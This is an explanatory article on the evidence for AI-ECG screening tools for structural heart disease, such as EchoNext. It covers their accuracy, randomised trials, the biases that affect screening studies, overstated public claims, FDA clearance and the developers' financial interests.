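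A normal echocardiogram after a positive result does not rule out later disease. *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* reports that people with a positive PRESENT-SHD result had two to four times the risk of later developing structural heart disease or heart failure, after accounting for age, sex and other illnesses. If 2% of people with a negative result developed either condition over a given period, 4% to 8% of those with a positive result would. A doctor could reasonably offer these patients another scan in a few years, but most would not develop either condition.

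A missed case does not by itself leave the patient worse off than without screening, since a doctor can still find the disease in the usual way. But a negative result can do harm if it makes the patient or doctor less likely to look for disease. A patient might put breathlessness down to age because the AI check was negative, or a doctor might cancel an echocardiogram that a murmur would otherwise have justified. How often this happens will depend partly on what patients are told. In opportunistic screening, people may not know that software has checked their ECG, so a negative result won't reassure them unless someone mentions it, though it may still influence a doctor who sees it in the record.

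## Does acting on the results improve patients' health?

An AI-ECG flag improves a patient's health only if it is correct and leads a doctor to order an echocardiogram that would not otherwise have happened, or not so soon. The result then has to change the patient's treatment, and the treatment has to work better than it would have later. A study can therefore test whether an AI-ECG is accurate, leads to more diagnoses, changes treatment or improves health. Most studies test only accuracy. Randomised trials have shown an increase in diagnoses, but only for a weak left ventricle. No randomised trial has yet shown that an AI-ECG for structural heart disease helps people live longer or feel better.

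Clinicians seem to recognise that detecting more disease may not improve outcomes. *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of a Deep Learning Model for Automated Screening* (Peck, Tabuena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 emergency clinicians before their hospital introduced EchoNext. Of these, 85% believed that such a tool would reduce missed diagnoses, but only 63% were confident that it would improve outcomes.

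### EchoNext's silent run

EchoNext's developers ran the model on ECGs from nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. According to Columbia University, it flagged more than 7,500 of them, or 9%. The patients' doctors did not know the model had been run. Over the following year, 55% of the flagged patients had their first echocardiogram anyway, and nearly three quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, about twice the rate among all patients having a first echocardiogram.

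This is good evidence of accuracy in everyday use. But nobody acted on the scores, so the run could not lead to extra diagnoses. The often-repeated figure of 2,000 missed cases is a projection. About 3,400 flagged patients had no scan. If nearly three quarters of them also had structural heart disease, roughly 2,500 cases would be undiagnosed, though Columbia University estimates about 2,000.

The projection assumes that the flagged patients without a scan resembled those who had one. They probably didn't, because doctors tend to scan patients who have other signs of disease, such as a murmur or swollen legs (verification bias). If the rate of disease among the unscanned patients was half that of the scanned patients, there were about 1,200 missed cases, and if it was a quarter, about 600. Some patients may also have had a scan at another hospital. Some of those with missed disease would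 have needed only better control of their blood pressure, because EchoNext's composite label includes moderately thickened walls.

The *Nature* paper on EchoNext also describes a small prospective study in which researchers scanned patients with no previous heart imaging and found undiagnosed structural heart disease. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of those cases ordinary care would soon have found.

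### Randomised trials of a weak left ventricle

In *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found three randomised trials of AI-ECG screening for a low ejection fraction. The best known is EAGLE, which Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published in 2021. It included 22,641 adults who had a routine ECG and no known heart failure. The researchers randomised 120 care teams instead of individual patients, so that no team would see AI results for only some of its patients. Teams in the intervention group saw the results in patients' electronic records.

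Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the intervention group had a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, compared with 1.6% in the control group. Among patients whom the model flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. The alerts therefore led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and ordinary care found about three quarters as many cases as care with alerts. Doctors who saw the alerts ordered an echocardiogram for about half of the flagged patients, compared with 38% in the control group, so many flags led to no scan.

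The Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), randomised 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. In the intervention group, a high-risk ECG triggered an alert on the doctor's screen. After 30 days, 1.5% of the intervention group had a new diagnosis of a low ejection fraction, compared with 1.1% of the control group.

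About 17% of patients in each group had an echocardiogram, so the extra diagnoses did not come from extra scans. Among flagged patients who had one, 34.2% (79 of 231) had a low ejection fraction in the intervention group and 20.2% (50 of 248) in the control group. The alerts presumably changed which flagged patients doctors chose to scan, though chance may explain part of the difference. The increase was clearest for ejection fractions of 31% to 40%, a range in which heart-failure drugs have proven benefits. The researchers excluded only patients with a low ejection fraction recorded in the previous 180 days, so some of the "new" diagnoses could have been old ones.

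The third trial, in Nigeria, analysed 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers. Its intervention combined a twelve-lead AI-ECG with a digital stethoscope that also records an ECG. Every woman in the intervention group had an echocardiogram at the start, whatever the software found, so the trial partly compares having an echocardiogram with not having one.

When Ahmed and colleagues pooled the three trials, AI-ECG screening increased new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people tested. They rate the certainty of this result as high in their text, but as low in their table because clinicians knew which patients had AI results and the trials differed in their methods. The low rating seems fairer for the size of the effect, although all three trials found an increase. They also report EAGLE's 19.5% as the PPV among patients who had a scan,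 but it was calculated among all flagged patients, so the PPV among those scanned was probably nearer 40%.

They repeated their search in September 2026 and found no further completed trials, only two in progress.

How many people have the next test also matters. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which software chose people at high risk of atrial fibrillation for testing. In the intervention group, 5.63% of high-risk people had a new diagnosis, compared with 4.93% in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among those who took the test, the rate was 9.41%, but comparing that rate with the whole control group's is not fair because people who accept a test may differ from those who don't.

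### From diagnosis to treatment

The trials provide little evidence about treatment. Ahmed and colleagues could not pool the data on drugs because the trials reported them inconsistently. In Taiwan, 29.3% of flagged patients in the intervention group saw a cardiologist, compared with 23.5% in the control group, but Tsai and colleagues added this analysis after looking at the data.

Even a clear diagnosis of severe valve disease does not always lead to treatment. The ALERT trial tested whether software alerts could help after a doctor had ordered an echocardiogram. The software looked for signs of severe aortic stenosis or mitral regurgitation with symptoms. Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients* reports that the trial included more than 700 US clinicians and over 2,000 echocardiograms. After 30 days, patients in the alert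 group were 27% more likely to have had a team of specialists review their case, and their odds of a valve procedure were 40% higher.

When the odds of having a procedure rise by 40%, the number of patients who have one rises by less. If 30% of the control group had a procedure, about 37.5% of the alert group did. ALERT is evidence that alerts changed treatment, but only for people who were already having an echocardiogram. It suggests that some patients found by AI-ECG screening would go untreated unless someone followed up their results.

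An AI-ECG flag can lead to treatment in individual cases. NewYork-Presbyterian describes a 45-year-old man who went to an emergency department with a cough and four days of worsening breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext flagged his ECG as part of a trial, and an echocardiogram then showed advanced heart muscle disease. He had a rare variant of the *LMNA* gene that can cause a dilated, weak heart and sudden death. Drugs did not stop his decline, and he had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis.

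ColumbiaDoctors' *Can AI Help Cardiologists Diagnose Structural Heart Disease?* mentions two more patients. One had severe aortic stenosis and received a new valve through a catheter. The other had severe mitral regurgitation and had a valve repaired.

The flag may well have saved the life of the man with the *LMNA* variant. But he was already breathless and getting worse, so he might have returned to hospital within weeks and had an echocardiogram then. Such cases may appear in publicity, but a single case cannot show what would have happened without the flag, or how many other patients had unnecessary scans.

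### Which conditions are better treated early?

The case for early treatment is strongest for a weak left ventricle. In the SOLVD Prevention trial of 1992, researchers gave enalapril or a placebo to 4,228 people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less who were not taking drugs for heart failure. Most had no symptoms. Over about three years, 30% of the enalapril group died or developed heart failure, compared with 39% of the placebo group. After 12 years, 51% of the enalapril group and 56% of the placebo group had died. Most participants had previously had a heart attack, so the benefit may be different for people whose weak ventricle is found through a routine ECG.

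The evidence for other conditions varies a lot:

| Condition | What an early diagnosis makes possible | Evidence that earlier treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction of 40% or less | Heart-failure drugs | Strong |
| Ejection fraction of 41% to 50% | A search for the cause, repeat scans | Weak |
| Severe aortic stenosis | A new valve before symptoms begin | Good for hospital admissions, uncertain for deaths |
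| Moderate aortic stenosis | Repeat scans | No clear benefit from early replacement |
| Severe mitral regurgitation from a faulty valve | Repair before the ventricle weakens | Mostly from observational studies |
| Aortic regurgitation | Repeat scans, so that surgery is not too late | Mostly from observational studies |
| Tricuspid regurgitation | Treatment of the cause | Very little in people without symptoms |
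| Thick wall from high blood pressure | Blood-pressure drugs | Strong, but a blood-pressure cuff finds the same patients |
| Cardiac amyloidosis | Drugs that slow the disease | Fairly good, as they do not reverse existing damage |
| Pulmonary hypertension | Treatment of the cause | Depends on the cause |

Moderate aortic stenosis matters most for screening because it is more common than severe stenosis among people without symptoms. No drug in general use slows the narrowing. In the 2024 TAVR UNLOAD trial, researchers found no clear benefit from replacing the valve early in patients with both moderate stenosis and a weak ventricle. The trial had only 178 participants, so a modest benefit remains possible.

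### Early valve replacement in severe aortic stenosis

Doctors used to wait for symptoms before replacing a severely narrowed aortic valve, because the operation has risks. The largest trial of early replacement is EARLY TAVR, which Philippe Généreux and colleagues published in 2024. They randomly assigned 901 people aged 65 or over with severe narrowing but no symptoms either to have a new valve inserted through a catheter straight away or to have regular check-ups. Most had taken a treadmill test, which confirmed that they had no symptoms.

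Over a median of 3.8 years, 26.8% of the early group died, had a stroke or had an unplanned hospital admission for heart or circulation problems, compared with 45.3% of the check-up group. Nearly all of the difference came from hospital admissions (20.9% against 41.7%). Deaths were similar, at 8.4% and 9.2%. Patients and doctors knew who was still waiting for a valve, which could have made patients in the check-up group quicker to report symptoms or their doctors quicker to admit them.

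EVOLVED, also from 2024, included 224 people without symptoms who had severe stenosis and scarring of the heart muscle on an MRI scan. Krithika Loganath and colleagues expected these patients to gain the most from early valve replacement. In the early group, 18% died or had an unplanned admission for aortic stenosis, compared with 23% of those who waited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer people in the early group had an unplanned admission for stenosis (6% against 17%), but about the same share died (14% against 13%).

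Généreux and colleagues later pooled these two trials with two smaller ones from Korea and Europe, covering 1,427 patients in total. Early replacement reduced unplanned admissions by more than half and strokes by more than a third. Fewer patients died with early replacement (9.7% against 13.7%), but the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect on deaths.

These results support screening only indirectly. Everyone in the trials already knew they had severe stenosis, and 87% of the check-up group in EARLY TAVR received a new valve during the trial, typically after less than a year. EARLY TAVR therefore compared immediate treatment with somewhat later treatment under close supervision. People with undiagnosed stenosis don't have that supervision, so they could benefit more from an early diagnosis than the participants did from early treatment. But the participants were fit enough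 for a trial, and many people found by screening would be frailer.

At a prevalence of 1%, EchoNext's stenosis output would flag about 2,000 of 10,000 people for an echocardiogram, including 55 of the 100 with moderate or severe aortic stenosis. If ten of the 100 cases are severe, the model might find eight of those. If all eight patients had early valve replacement and benefited as much as the patients in EARLY TAVR, one or two of them would avoid a death, stroke or unplanned admission over the next four years. Most of the other 47 patients found with stenosis would have repeat scans. The echocardiograms would also find other conditions, and this estimate doesn't include the benefit of finding those.

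### Why early diagnosis can look better than it is

Survival time after diagnosis can be a very misleading measure of screening, because an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if patients die at the same age. This is called lead-time bias. Cardiovascular News' *AI-based ECG technology may improve aortic stenosis mortality prediction* reports that one model can detect aortic stenosis up to 4.5 years before a patient has a new valve. Suppose 100 people develop symptoms of stenosis at 80, are diagnosed then, and die at 84. None of them live for five years after diagnosis. If a model finds the disease at 75 and a half but treatment makes no difference, all 100 still die at 84, but they now live for more than five years after diagnosis.

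In reality, the disease would not progress at the same speed in all 100 people. Suppose 50 of them go from detectable stenosis to symptoms in two years and the other 50 take ten. An ECG at a random moment is five times as likely to fall within the ten-year period as within the two-year one, so about five out of six cases found by a single round of screening would be slow ones. Because of this effect, called length bias, patients found by screening would do better than those who come to a doctor with symptoms, even if screening did nothing for them.

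Some of the slow cases would never have caused symptoms. If one of the 100 has moderate stenosis and dies of pneumonia before the stenosis causes symptoms, the diagnosis will have led only to repeat scans, worry and perhaps a procedure. This is called overdiagnosis, and it differs from a false positive because the stenosis is real. Overdiagnosis is probably common in screening for valve disease, since many of the people found are in their late seventies or older and have moderate disease, but nobody has measured how common it is.

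A randomised trial avoids all three problems if researchers compare deaths or hospital admissions among everyone they randomised, not just those diagnosed. Counting diagnoses is not enough, because an overdiagnosed case would count as a success. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the trials on low ejection fraction cannot rule out lead-time bias or overdiagnosis.

### Trials that measured deaths

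The most direct test of screening for structural heart disease did not use AI. In the 1990s, researchers in Tromsø, Norway, randomised 6,861 middle-aged people from the general population to have an echocardiogram or not. Haakon Lindekleiv and colleagues reported in 2013 that, of the 3,272 people in the screening group, 8.9% were referred after an abnormal scan and 7.6% had heart or valve disease confirmed by further examination. After 15 years, 26.9% of the screening group and 27.6% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio for death was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.06).

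The Tromsø trial seriously weakens the argument that finding structural heart disease must be worthwhile. Everyone in the screening group was offered the reference test, so an AI-ECG would have found fewer cases in the same people. But the trial began before doctors could replace a valve through a catheter and before several of today's heart-failure drugs existed. The participants were also younger than the people most likely to have serious valve disease. The result rules out a large reduction in deaths in a similar population, but not a benefit for older people today.

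One randomised trial of an AI-ECG has found fewer deaths, but its model estimated the risk of dying and did not look for structural disease. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues, from the same Taiwanese hospital as Tsai, reported the trial of 15,965 patients in 2024. In the intervention group, doctors received an alert when a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. After 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Hospital patients can deteriorate within hours, so quicker attention could plausibly save some of them, but screening for a valve disease that develops over years offers no such quick benefit.

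In Tsai and colleagues' trial, 4.3% of the intervention group and 4.5% of the control group died within 30 days, but we can conclude very little from this difference. Only about four in every 1,000 patients gained a diagnosis. Even if one in five of them would have died within the month and treatment saved them all, the death rate would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points. The trial could measure the difference only to within about 0.7 points either way.

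Any trial testing whether screening reduces deaths faces the same difficulty. Suppose screening finds a treatable condition in 2% of people, and early treatment lowers their risk of dying over 15 years from 50% to 40%. That is a large benefit for them, but deaths in the whole population fall by only 0.2 percentage points. If about 27% of people would die over those 15 years, as in Tromsø, the trial would need roughly 770,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

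A more practical trial would run the model on everyone but compare only the flagged patients, showing doctors the flag in one group but not the other. If the flagged tenth of the population included all the treatable cases, a fifth of flagged patients would be treatable, and the difference in deaths between the groups would be 2 percentage points. With about a 40% risk of death among flagged patients, about 9,400 in each group would be enough to detect that difference. Finding that many would mean running the model on about 190,000 people, a little over twice as many as in EchoNext's silent run. Using hospital admissions for heart failure as the outcome would probably give an answer sooner.

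### Trials under way

None of the main trials now in progress has deaths or hospital admissions as its primary outcome.

VALVE-AI, at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, is the first large randomised trial of an AI-ECG for valve disease. According to Clinical Trials Finder's *The VALVE-AI Trial*, it began in July 2025, is still recruiting and will include 8,648 people aged 60 to 85. They must have had an ECG within the past year, but no echocardiogram in the three years before it and no known valve disease. People whom the model classifies as high-risk will have an echocardiogram if they are in the intervention group and receive their usual care if they are in the control group. The researchers will compare how many cases of moderate or severe valve disease they find in each group.

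The intervention group will almost certainly have more diagnoses, because all its high-risk members will have a scan and most high-risk people in the control group probably won't. The number of scans per case and the share of severe cases will be more informative than the number of diagnoses. To show that the model itself is useful, researchers would need a third group in which they scanned the same number of people chosen by age alone.

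HEART-AI is a randomised trial of EchoNext at the Montreal Heart Institute, with a planned enrolment of 16,160 patients. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*, doctors will see the EchoNext score and a recommended scan priority for some new patients but not others. The main outcome is the time from the first ECG to a diagnosis of structural heart disease. A shorter wait is useful when the disease is serious, but the trial's definition also includes mild weakness of the right ventricle and an estimated systolic pressure in the lung arteries of 25 mmHg or more, a level many healthy adults have.

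The man who had the heart transplant was a participant in SAGE, a trial of EchoNext in emergency departments. NewYork-Presbyterian says the trial aims to test whether screening improves the detection and management of structural heart disease, so it may provide evidence about treatment as well as diagnosis. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) reported that EchoNext's trial covered eight emergency departments and would end in 2026. FindATrial's *Using AI to find hidden structural heart problems from ECGs* describes a US government-funded project with the same aim in six departments, where people flagged by the model are referred for an echocardiogram. This project may be part of the same work. SAGE's main results are not yet available.

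## How do public claims about these tools go beyond the evidence?

Public claims about AI-ECG tools are usually based on a real result but leave out details that limit it, such as which disease was studied, which patients were tested or how many healthy people the tool flagged.

### "Up to 90% of valve disease"

In late August 2026, researchers from Imperial College London presented an AI-ECG tool at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Munich. The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds* reported that the tool identified up to 90% of valve disease cases in a trial of 67,000 US patients. Five national newspapers also covered the research, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026).

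The 90% figure applies only to aortic stenosis, and only to a small part of the 67,000 patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds* gives separate results for two groups. The charity, which funded the research, does not give specificities, so those in the last column of the table are estimates.

| Condition | Patients tested | Sensitivity | AUROC | Estimated specificity |
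|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | 5,442 | 77% | 0.86 | 78% |
| Weak left ventricle | 61,520 | 81% | 0.90 | 82% |
| Aortic stenosis | 5,442 | 90% | 0.85 | 57% |
| Aortic stenosis | 61,520 | 80% | 0.73 | 51% |

The two headline figures, 81% for heart failure and 90% for valve disease, are each the better of two results, and they come from different groups. If aortic stenosis was equally common in both groups, the tool found about 81% of the aortic stenosis cases across them. The charity says performance varied between valves but gives no figures for the other valves, so nothing supports applying the 90% to valve disease in general.

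The estimated specificities come from the same bell-curve formula as EchoNext's estimated AUROCs, rearranged:

*z*_spec = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − *z*_sens

Φ⁻¹(AUROC) is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to its left equals the AUROC. For aortic stenosis in the larger group, the formula gives 1.414 × 0.613 − 0.842, or 0.025. The area to the left of that point, which is the specificity, is about 51%. The tool therefore found 80% of the cases by flagging roughly half of all patients. Among 10,000 patients, 450 of whom have stenosis, it would find 360 cases and falsely flag about 4,700 others. A flag would increase a patient's chance of stenosis from 4.5% to only about 7%.

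The smaller group was probably not an outside test. The Imperial team trained the tool on 72,475 ECGs with linked scan results. Zhou and colleagues report that Columbia University's public EchoNext data has 72,475 ECGs for training and 5,442 for testing, and *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate ECG models, gives the same figures. Both numbers match those for the Imperial tool. The British Heart Foundation does not name the dataset, but a coincidence is very unlikely. No patient appears in both sets, so the tool had not seen the test patients. But they came from the hospital that supplied the training data, so the result from the larger group is the better guide.

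Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. About 5.3% of the patients in Columbia's test set, or roughly 290 people, have aortic stenosis. That number of cases would put the true sensitivity there between about 86% and 93%.

If the datasets do match, we can also compare Imperial's tool with the Columbia mini model on the same test set. Imperial's tool had an AUROC of 0.85 for aortic stenosis and 0.86 for a low ejection fraction, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for the Columbia model. The Imperial team first trained its network on 10.6 million ECGs and the clinical reports describing them, but the extra training seems to have made little difference for these two conditions.

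Ahmed El-Medany, who led the analysis, called the tool "superhuman". In the British Heart Foundation's *Superhuman AI-powered ECGs move a step closer to clinical use*, Arunashis Sau, another member of the group, says the word refers to things "that no cardiologist, no matter how expert, can do". The word is defensible if it refers only to reading ECGs, since doctors often see nothing specific on the ECG of a patient with a weak ventricle. But neither of the charity's accounts describes testing the tool against doctors, and doctors can also find aortic stenosis with a stethoscope.

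The researchers state that the tool cannot diagnose or rule out either disease on its own. Fu Siong Ng, the senior investigator, proposes using it to decide which patients on a waiting list should have an echocardiogram first. This is a good way to limit the harm from false alarms, because everyone on the list eventually has a scan.

Using the tool to order a waiting list could work well for a weak ventricle. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting and 113 of them have a weak ventricle, the same share as in EchoNext's FDA test. At the larger group's accuracy, the tool would flag about 247 people, including 92 of the 113. The first 247 people in random order would include only about 28. The gain is smaller for aortic stenosis. The tool would flag about 500 people, including 36 of the 45 who have it, while the first 500 in random order would include about 23.

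However, Ng also wants to find valve disease in anyone who comes in for an ECG. Those people are not already waiting for a scan, so each false positive would add a scan. The team is now testing the tool on ECGs from 590 patients in London and Bristol. If 4.5% of them have aortic stenosis, the study will include about 27 cases, and its estimate of sensitivity could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

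### "More accurate than cardiologists"

NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced that, on 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext "accurately identified 77% of structural heart problems", while 13 cardiologists had an accuracy of 64%. The comparison comes from the *Nature* paper on EchoNext, and Columbia University, Physics World and TechTarget repeat it in similar words. EchoNext's 77% therefore reads as a sensitivity (the share of disease cases detected), while the cardiologists' 64% reads as an accuracy (the share of all ECGs, from people with and without disease, classified correctly).

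Both figures are in fact accuracies. Abbaoui and colleagues, some of whom helped develop EchoNext, report the full results. The last row is an estimate from the bell-curve formula.

| | EchoNext | Cardiologists alone | Cardiologists shown EchoNext's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 64.0% | 69.2% |
| Sensitivity | 72.6% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Estimated AUROC | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

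EchoNext identified 73% of the people with disease, compared with 61% for the cardiologists. The study used only 150 ECGs. The 3,200 figure is the number of reviews, according to an earlier account from NewYork-Presbyterian, or about 21 per ECG, half with AI assistance and half without. The percentages are consistent with 62 people with disease and 88 without. EchoNext would then have flagged 45 of the 62 and 17 of the 88, while the cardiologists would have flagged about 38 and 30 on average. With so few ECGs, EchoNext's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 83%, though even 70% is higher than the cardiologists' average.

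Accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends on how common the disease is. Calling all 150 ECGs healthy would have been right 59% of the time, only five percentage points below the cardiologists. In OxVALVE, where 6.4% of participants had undiagnosed moderate or severe valve disease, the same rule would have been 94% accurate while missing every case.

EchoNext's higher AUROC suggests a real advantage, but patterns that people cannot see may not explain all of it. The cardiologists were given each patient's age, sex, heart rate and ECG intervals as well as the waveform. Zhou and colleagues' simple regression used seven such variables without the waveform, and its AUROC was 0.748 in patients from the same hospital, higher than the 0.69 estimated for the cardiologists. Part of EchoNext's advantage may therefore arise because cardiologists have never learned how much weight to give these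 variables when judging whether a patient has structural disease.

Cardiologists have had little reason to learn to diagnose structural heart disease from an ECG alone, because they do not normally do so. Pierre Elias told Physics World that medical school had taught him that heart failure and valve disease could not be diagnosed this way. A cardiologist who suspects valve disease asks about symptoms, listens to the heart and orders an echocardiogram. The readers in the study could not examine the patients or see their medical histories.

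The last column of the table is closer to how EchoNext would be used, because the product gives its result to a doctor. Seeing the result raised the cardiologists' accuracy by five percentage points, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the same ECGs a second time. They were still less accurate than EchoNext alone, so when they overruled it, they were wrong more often than right.

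EchoNext's developers could reply that reading the ECG alone is a realistic baseline for opportunistic screening, because many people have an ECG to check their heart rhythm without anyone considering an echocardiogram. For these patients, the important question is whether software can get more from the recording than the doctor did, and the study is fairly good evidence that it can. But it doesn't show that EchoNext is better at finding heart disease than a cardiologist who sees the patient in person.

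### "FDA approved"

The FDA cleared EchoNext, but NewYork-Presbyterian, Columbia University and Pathway Labs, the name under which Pathwai markets EchoNext, all announced an "approval". Approval is a different decision, mainly for high-risk devices such as artificial heart valves, and the manufacturer has to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. For clearance, also called a 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

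The older product is Viz HCM, software that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on a twelve-lead ECG. Both products send a doctor a yes-or-no notification about a patient who may need further tests. Two products can be equivalent in this sense without being equally accurate. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is one of the conditions that AI-ECG models detect best. EchoNext's clearance also covers aortic stenosis, and its stenosis output misses 45% of cases.

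Earlier clearances also undermine NewYork-Presbyterian's claim of the world's first FDA clearance for AI that detects hidden heart disease from ECGs. The FDA had already cleared Viz HCM for one such disease, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and had cleared several tools for detecting a low ejection fraction since 2023. In its headline, Pathway Labs claims the first clearance for AI that covers multiple heart conditions, which is easier to defend.

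The FDA cleared EchoNext for use in adults without a pacemaker, alongside doctors' normal care. According to the FDA summary, doctors should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis" or to rule out the need for further tests. Yet in NewYork-Presbyterian's announcement, Elias says that "we are able to diagnose critical, high-risk conditions that the human eye can't". Pathway Labs' version of the quotation has "detect" instead of "diagnose", which fits the clearance better.

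In its letter to Pathwai, the FDA points out that device labelling must be truthful. It also refers the company to a regulation, "Misbranding by reference to premarket notification", under which clearance does not mean official approval.

The FDA summary also gives conflicting descriptions of its study, as both retrospective and prospectively enrolled. The difference matters because researchers in a prospective study decide whom to include before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick favourable patients. The summary describes extracting results from finished echocardiogram reports, which sounds more like a study of existing records. Unless Pathwai clarifies this, the study should not be cited as a prospective test.

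A patient who reads "approved" may assume the FDA found that EchoNext improves people's health, but the agency made no such finding. In the developers' defence, "approved" is common shorthand, and NewYork-Presbyterian correctly writes "FDA-cleared" on its page for doctors. The clearance is also based on a large study at four health systems, and the published results include the weak ones.

### How many cleared devices have evidence of benefit?

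Very few AI devices have been tested in a trial that measured patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026). Only three devices had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

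Nearly three quarters of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 500 patients, 82% measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar, and manufacturers ran 94%. The trials are this limited mainly because clearance does not require more. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, reports that 97.1% of the AI devices in an earlier count of 1,016 reached the market through the 510(k) route.

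The true number of tested devices is probably somewhat higher, because Abulibdeh and colleagues could count only trials and results that manufacturers had made public. Many of the devices may not need an outcome trial. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that 78% are for radiology. A program that only sharpens a scan raises fewer questions than one that sends apparently healthy people for further tests. About 9% of the devices, or roughly 120, are for heart disease.

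The FDA cleared EchoNext six months too late for it to be included in the census. The study behind its clearance was far larger than most of the 34 trials, and randomised trials of the tool are in progress. But EchoNext would not count as a fourth device with results on patients' health if Abulibdeh and colleagues repeated their census today.

### Comparisons with mammograms and colonoscopies

Elias repeatedly says in announcements that medicine has mammograms and colonoscopies but no equivalent screening test for most forms of heart disease. The comparison suggests that EchoNext could be that test.

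Large randomised trials have tested both mammography and colonoscopy. A British expert panel concluded in 2012 that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20%. The evidence for colonoscopy is more mixed. In NordICC, a trial of about 85,000 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden, an invitation to colonoscopy lowered the ten-year risk of bowel cancer from 1.20% to 0.98%. The risk of dying from bowel cancer was 0.28% in the invited group and 0.31% in the uninvited group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance, partly because fewer than half of those invited had the test. No trial of EchoNext has reported comparable results, and the Tromsø trial, which offered people an echocardiogram directly, found no clear reduction in deaths.

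EchoNext also works differently from a mammogram or a colonoscopy, because it only helps to decide who should have an echocardiogram. A mammogram is an image of the breast, and during a colonoscopy a doctor can remove a growth before it becomes cancer. A closer equivalent to EchoNext is the stool test that many countries use to choose whom to send for a colonoscopy.

In Pathway Labs' release, Elias calls heart disease the world's most common cause of death and says there has never been an equivalent form of early detection for it. Most deaths from heart disease result from narrowed or blocked coronary arteries, which EchoNext is not designed to detect. Abbaoui and colleagues, who include Elias, define structural heart disease as "non-coronary". Doctors already screen for the main causes of coronary disease by measuring blood pressure and cholesterol.

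Elias has also said that EchoNext may turn the world's estimated 400 million ECGs a year into 400 million chances to screen. But many of these ECGs are repeats or come from people who already have a heart diagnosis. In its silent run, EchoNext flagged 9% of patients who had never had an echocardiogram. At that rate, 400 million ECGs would produce 36 million flags, far more than cardiology departments could easily follow up.

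The fairest reading of the comparison is that it describes a real gap, since no routine test looks for structural heart disease in people without symptoms. Elias has been more careful elsewhere. In 2025 he told Physics World that his first priority was to produce evidence that the technology is safe, effective and valuable to patients. In a 2026 review, he and his co-authors concluded that data on patient outcomes are needed "before broad deployment". Yet EchoNext is already free to doctors on OpenEvidence, a platform that NewYork-Presbyterian says 650,000 US physicians use. Each doctor has to choose to submit an ECG, so this is not mass screening, but it makes EchoNext widely available before those outcome data exist.

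### Payment and financial interests

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals about $136 for each outpatient AI-ECG reading in 2026. Hodson (2026) reports this figure from an announcement by HeartSciences, which sells software that lets hospitals use AI-ECG models. The company tells readers to expect a multi-billion-dollar market.

A fee per reading rewards doing more readings, whether or not they help anyone. In the pooled trials of screening for a low ejection fraction, testing 204 people led to one extra diagnosis. At $136 each, the readings alone would cost about $28,000 per extra diagnosis. That figure leaves out the echocardiograms and any savings from early treatment, so it isn't a full estimate of cost-effectiveness. Medicare also won't necessarily pay for software to check every routine ECG just because a fee exists.

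Many of the people making these claims have a financial interest in them. Elias founded and runs Pathway Labs, and he is also NewYork-Presbyterian's medical director for AI. The hospital contributed to the company's $8.5 million funding round, so its press release promotes a product it has invested in. Columbia University has applied for a patent on the algorithm, and Elias is one of the four inventors, according to Elias and Finer. Imperial's Ng and Sau are the chief medical officer and chief scientific officer of Cardiovolt.ai, which aims to bring their group's models into hospitals.

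These interests do not make the results wrong. Ng argues that a company is the most likely way to get the technology into hospitals, and he may be right. EchoNext's developers have also made their work unusually easy to check by releasing the model, which Otabor and colleagues needed for their independent test in Boston. The least favorable figures for EchoNext, such as its 55% sensitivity for aortic stenosis, come from a summary that Pathwai itself prepared.

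### Questions to ask about a claim

- Which disease does the percentage refer to, and how severe does it have to be?
- Is the figure a sensitivity, an accuracy or an AUROC? If it is a sensitivity, how many people without the disease did the tool flag?
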